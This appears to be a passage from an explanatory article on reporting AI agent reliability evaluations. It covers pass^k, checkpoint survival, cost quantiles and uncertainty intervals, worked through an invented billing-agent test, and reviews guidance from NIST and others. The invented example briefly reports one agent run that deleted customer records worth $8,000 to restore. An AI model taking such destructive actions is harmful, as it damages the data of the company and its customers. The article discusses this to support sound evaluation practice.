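- **Success against human time, with the spread at each length.** Tasks of the same length can differ so much that the average describes few of them.
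- **Pass^k, for a k that matches the intended use.** Someone who depends on the same job every night needs to know how often the agent gets it right several times in a row.
- **The share of runs still correct at fixed checkpoints.** This shows where runs go wrong and therefore where a person should check the work.
- **Upper quantiles of time and cost, with stopped runs marked.** The slowest runs can dominate the bill, and a time limit makes them look shorter than they are.
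- **The worst losses, listed one by one.** A few hundred runs are too few to average a rare loss reliably, but readers can judge whether the same thing could happen to them.
- **Upper bounds for harmful events that never occurred.** Seeing none in a few hundred runs doesn't make the rate zero.
- **The conditions of the test.** Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers, and evidence for the exact system in use. If the developer changes the model, prompt or tools, the old results may no longer apply.

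### An invented evaluation of 40 tasks

The data in this example are invented. A company that sells billing software wants an agent to do maintenance jobs overnight, with nobody checking the results before they go live. The company writes 40 test tasks covering ten kinds of job, such as importing invoices and calculating tax. Each kind has four tasks, which would take a skilled person 15 minutes, one hour, four hours and 16 hours. The agent attempts every task eight times on a copy of the company's data, with a four-hour limit on each run.

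The one-line report is that the agent succeeded in 75% of runs. The company estimates that a failure costs it twice as much as a success saves, so the agent saves money overall if it succeeds more than two thirds of the time. Based on this report, the company would use the agent for every job.

The fuller report starts with the results by length.

| Human time | Success rate | Tasks solved in all 8 runs | In some runs | In none | Four successes in a row (pass^4) |
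|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 9 | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 1 hour | 88% | 7 | 3 | 0 | 77% |
| 4 hours | 70% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 57% |
| 16 hours | 44% | 2 | 5 | 3 | 26% |
| All | 75% | 23 | 12 | 5 | 64% |

The agent's success rate is well below two thirds on 16-hour jobs and just above it on four-hour jobs. The rate also varies by kind of job, from 25% to 100% over the four tasks of each kind. The agent did worst on jobs involving an outside payment provider, where it failed seven of its eight runs even on the one-hour task.

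The company also set checkpoints in the 16-hour tasks. Of the 80 runs, 76 reproduced the problem, 50 found the right cause, 40 wrote a working change and 35 finished everything correctly. More than half of the 45 failures came between reproducing the problem and finding its cause. Of the runs that found the cause, 70% succeeded. The company should not expect the same rate if a person supplied the cause, because the runs that found it were mostly on easier tasks. It can test this by giving the agent the right cause on tasks the agent usually fails.

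The median run took 9 minutes, but one in ten took more than 70 minutes and one in 20 took more than about two hours. The 99% quantile is above four hours, but its exact value is unknown because the four-hour limit stopped six runs, all on 16-hour tasks. Counting those six as four hours each, the mean is at least 27 minutes. The company scored the six stopped runs as failures. If all six would have succeeded with more time, success on the 16-hour tasks would be 51%, still below two thirds.

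One run deleted customer records that would have cost $8,000 to restore, and the next largest loss was $400. Averaged over 320 runs, the deletion adds $25 per run, but an estimate based on one event is very imprecise. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the deletion rate would be 0.01% to 1.7%, or less than $1 to about $140 per run.

The agent did not send customer data outside the company in any run. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the leak rate would be about 0.9%. But if the agent leaked data only on a few kinds of task, and always on those, 40 tasks would only limit the rate to about 7%.

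After reading the fuller report, the company changes its plan. It lets the agent work unattended on jobs of up to an hour, except those involving the payment provider, and removes the agent's permission to delete records. It has a person check four-hour jobs before they go live. For 16-hour jobs, it starts a trial in which a person confirms the cause before the agent writes any code.

The agent succeeded in 98% of test runs on the jobs it may now do unattended. That figure overstates its reliability, because the company excluded the payment jobs after seeing the agent fail them. The company needs to test the agent on new tasks to find out how well it does under the new rules.

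### How uncertain is the 75%?

The right interval depends on what the 75% describes. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises a February 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes the success rate on the questions in the test (benchmark accuracy) from the success rate on the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). The table gives four intervals for the invented data.

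| What the calculation assumes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Only these 40 tasks matter | 72–78% |
| The 320 runs are unrelated | 70–80% |
| The 40 tasks are a random sample of unrelated tasks | 63–87% |
| The ten kinds of job are a random sample of kinds | 57–93% |

The first interval is for benchmark accuracy, and the last two are for generalized accuracy. The second, which a standard formula gives for 240 successes in 320 runs, is too wide for benchmark accuracy and too narrow for generalized accuracy.

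The company should use the last row because it cares about future jobs, and tasks of the same kind tend to succeed or fail together. That row's interval is calculated by averaging the results for each kind of job and taking the standard deviation of the ten averages, which is 25.8 percentage points. Dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 8.1 points, and multiplying by 2.26, the t-value for ten groups, gives a margin of 18 points. The interval includes the two-thirds level, so even the original decision to use the agent for everything had weaker support than the 75% suggested.

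These intervals can still be too narrow when nearly every run succeeds. Suppose one in five 15-minute jobs is a kind the agent always fails. A test of ten 15-minute jobs would include none of that kind 11% of the time.

A statistical model of task difficulty can narrow the intervals. NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate difficulty and ability together, like the item-response models that Moss used. When NIST researchers tried them on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, the intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower than with simple averages. This improvement depends on extra assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, offers similar tools for evaluations with several nested levels, such as runs within tasks within families.

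Such models also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated runs of the same question, which an average combines. In NIST's data, the language models scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. But success varied more between questions on the table problems than on the logic questions, and less between runs of the same question. Retrying would therefore tend to help more with the logic questions, if someone could recognise a right answer.

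### More tasks or more repeats?

With a fixed number of runs, an evaluator can test many tasks a few times each or a few tasks many times. If the tasks are unrelated, the standard error of the average success rate is

√(B/m + W/(m × k)),

where m is the number of tasks and k the number of runs on each. B is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. In the invented data, B is about 0.136 and W about 0.055. The table shows what other ways of using 320 runs would have achieved.

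| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of the average | Pass^k available up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 1 | 2.4 points | k = 1 |
| 160 | 2 | 3.2 points | k = 2 |
| 80 | 4 | 4.3 points | k = 4 |
| 40 | 8 | 6.0 points | k = 8 |
| 20 | 16 | 8.3 points | k = 16 |

More tasks always give a more precise average for the same number of runs. But a new task also costs something to write, check and time with skilled people. If a new task costs R times as much as a run, the most precise average for the money comes from

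k = √(R × W/B).

For the invented data, the best choice is about three runs per task when a new task costs 20 times as much as a run (R = 20). Eight runs would be best only if a new task cost about 160 times as much, which is possible for tasks that take people days to complete.

Evaluators can use a different k for different tasks. The company could have written 100 tasks, run 20 of them eight times and run the other 80 twice, again using 320 runs. The standard error of the average would fall from 6.0 to 4.0 points, and that of pass^4 would rise from about 7 to 10 points. The company should choose the 20 tasks at random. If it gave the extra runs only to tasks that the agent had failed, their results would not represent the rest.

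Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, covers the same kind of planning. It opens with a team that ranks ten language models on a benchmark. A colleague reruns the evaluation the next day and gets a different ranking. Running two agents on the same tasks helps a great deal in ranking them. The evaluator can then take the difference between their results on each task, which removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder for both.

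### What to settle before the first run

Evaluators should choose the checkpoints in the plan, before reading any failed runs, because otherwise they can place them to make the failures look early or late. Every run of a task should use the same checkpoints, preferably scored by a program. If agents sometimes repair mistakes between checkpoints, the report should give both the share of runs that are correct at each checkpoint and the share that have been correct at every checkpoint so far. The first share can rise after a repair, so only the second is a survival curve.

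Evaluators should also write a few tasks in two lengths. The short version might be to correct a tax calculation, and the long one to correct it and then reissue last year's invoices. Scoring both at the point where the calculation should be right tests the prefix assumption. If length made no difference, the agent would do worse on the shared part of the long version in nine or more of ten such pairs only about 1% of the time. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Mahendrakar has also recommended using length-controlled versions of realistic tasks and reporting the distribution of success on each task over repeated attempts.

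Evaluators often adjust an agent's prompts and settings to improve its performance. If they do this on the same tasks they report, the results will be too good. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in measuring what a model can do. It suggests using 70–80% of the test items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final result, which would leave the billing company with only 8 to 12 tasks to report. It also says that these shares are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items matters more, so the company would do better to tune on a small separate set. That set should contain other kinds of job, since tuning on one tax task may improve results on the next.

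Before testing, the company should also choose k, the time limit and the success rate it requires. With eight kinds of result to choose from, someone who wants to deploy the agent can usually find one that looks good.

### A survival curve from 84,540 runs

Few evaluations so far report survival over the course of a run. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) is a large example based on the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the run, or wait, and it got twice as much if it waited through all 20. The researchers counted taking the small reward as failure and treated runs that reached the end as censored.

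About 82% of runs reached the end. 6.2% of runs failed at the first step, and the risk averaged about 0.7% at each later one. Someone who had only the completion rate and assumed a constant risk would calculate about 1% per step. The eight language models also failed at different times. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low risk throughout. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mostly early, so a check after the first few steps would catch most of their failures. The same check would miss the late failures of Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, which had one period of high risk early and another late.

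The curves need careful interpretation because each combines very different conditions. Bogdanov and colleagues told some agents to act as a child, an adult or an older person, and some to crave the treat. At any step, the odds of failure were almost nine times as high for agents acting as a child as for those acting as an adult. Part of the fall in overall risk may therefore come from mixing groups, as can happen when easy and hard tasks are combined. Bogdanov and colleagues also fitted a model of the risk at each step that accounts for these instructions. Separate curves for each persona would make the pattern easier to judge.

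A report should state what it averages over. For example, the paper gives a failure rate of 17.6%, but 14,025 failures in 84,540 runs is 16.6%. The higher figure appears to be the average of the rates for each experimental condition, and the conditions did not all have the same number of runs.

This was an artificial task for older language models, and taking a treat early is a choice rather than a failure of ability. The results are therefore weak evidence about how agents do long jobs, but the same reporting method would work for any task with fixed checkpoints.

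### What official guidance asks for

NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmarks in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary and aimed mainly at technical staff who evaluate AI systems, including agents. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results.

In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the Princeton University team behind the reliability leaderboard asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It already suggests publishing results for individual test items and mentions measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice, but the team asked NIST to also recommend reporting the variance on each task, the worst outcomes and how severity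 is distributed. The team also wanted evaluators to publish transcripts so that others can check them for broken rules.

The international network's guidance, published in July 2026, represents ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It recommends several runs per item, enough items to detect the differences of interest, and an interval or standard error with each result. It says averages are useful for headline comparisons but insufficient on their own, and suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk. These recommendations support fuller reporting, but the guidance does not cover tests of agents. It notes that many of its practices still apply to those tests and refers readers to other sources for the rest, including the Princeton team's paper.

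Rabanser and colleagues write that agent benchmarks typically report one accuracy figure from one run in a fixed environment. METR, by contrast, repeats its tasks, gives confidence intervals for its time-horizon estimates and publishes the results of individual runs. Some developers describe harmful runs in detail when they release a model. These accounts would be more useful if they also gave the number of runs in which the agent could have done the same harm.

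### Is it worth the trouble?

Cost is the most practical objection. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average cost per run, 320 runs would cost about $590. At $100 per run, they would cost $32,000, and many evaluators could not afford to repeat every long task. The international network leaves open which practices evaluators with little money should prioritize. These evaluators should first report counts for each task, mark stopped runs and list the worst losses, because these steps require almost no extra runs. They could then repeat a random subset of tasks.

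Which of two agents ranks higher can depend on how someone plans to use them. This is the reply to a second objection, that buyers want a ranking and a page of figures doesn't give them one. For example, the agent in the invented evaluation could rank above or below an agent that has an 80% chance of success on every task, depending on the use.

| | Agent in the evaluation | Agent with 80% on every task |
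|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 75% | 80% |
| At least one of four succeeds | 84% | 99.8% |
| All four succeed | 64% | 41% |

The second agent is better for a programmer who can test four attempts and keep one that works. The first is better for a job that has to go right every night, if the company finds out beforehand which jobs that agent can do. A leaderboard can still rank agents if it ranks them separately for each use.

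A plain average is most defensible when an agent does many small tasks and its errors are easy to fix. Suppose an agent sorts 10,000 support messages a month, gets 5% wrong, and each mistake costs $2 to correct. The company should expect to pay $1,000 a month for corrections, and if the errors are independent, the total will usually be within $90 of that. The expected cost is the same whether or not the agent fails on the same messages every time. Reporting pass^k and a list of the worst runs would add almost nothing.

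Even here, the average has to reflect the real mix of work. If half of the billing company's jobs take a person 15 minutes, 30% take an hour, 15% take four hours and 5% take 16 hours, the agent's expected success rate is 88% instead of 75%. The average is also not enough if mistakes go unnoticed, if a single mistake can cost far more than $2, or if one faulty update can spoil thousands of messages.

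The reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to a programmer who reviews its code, but unacceptable if its output takes effect immediately. The table lists the figures that matter most for common decisions.

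| Decision | Most useful figures |
|---|---|
| Budgeting for many small tasks with cheap mistakes | Mean success and mean cost over the real mix of tasks |
| Using an agent when someone can recognise a good result | Chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and the cost of all k |
| Repeating the same job without review | Pass^k, and which tasks the agent solves every time |
| Handing over one long job | Success on that kind of work at that length, with its spread |
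| Deciding where a person should step in | Share of runs still correct at each checkpoint |
| Setting a deadline or a spending limit | Upper quantiles, with stopped runs marked |
| Granting a permission that could do damage | Worst losses, the largest possible loss, and bounds for events not seen |
| Choosing between two agents | Difference on the same tasks, with an interval that allows for task families |
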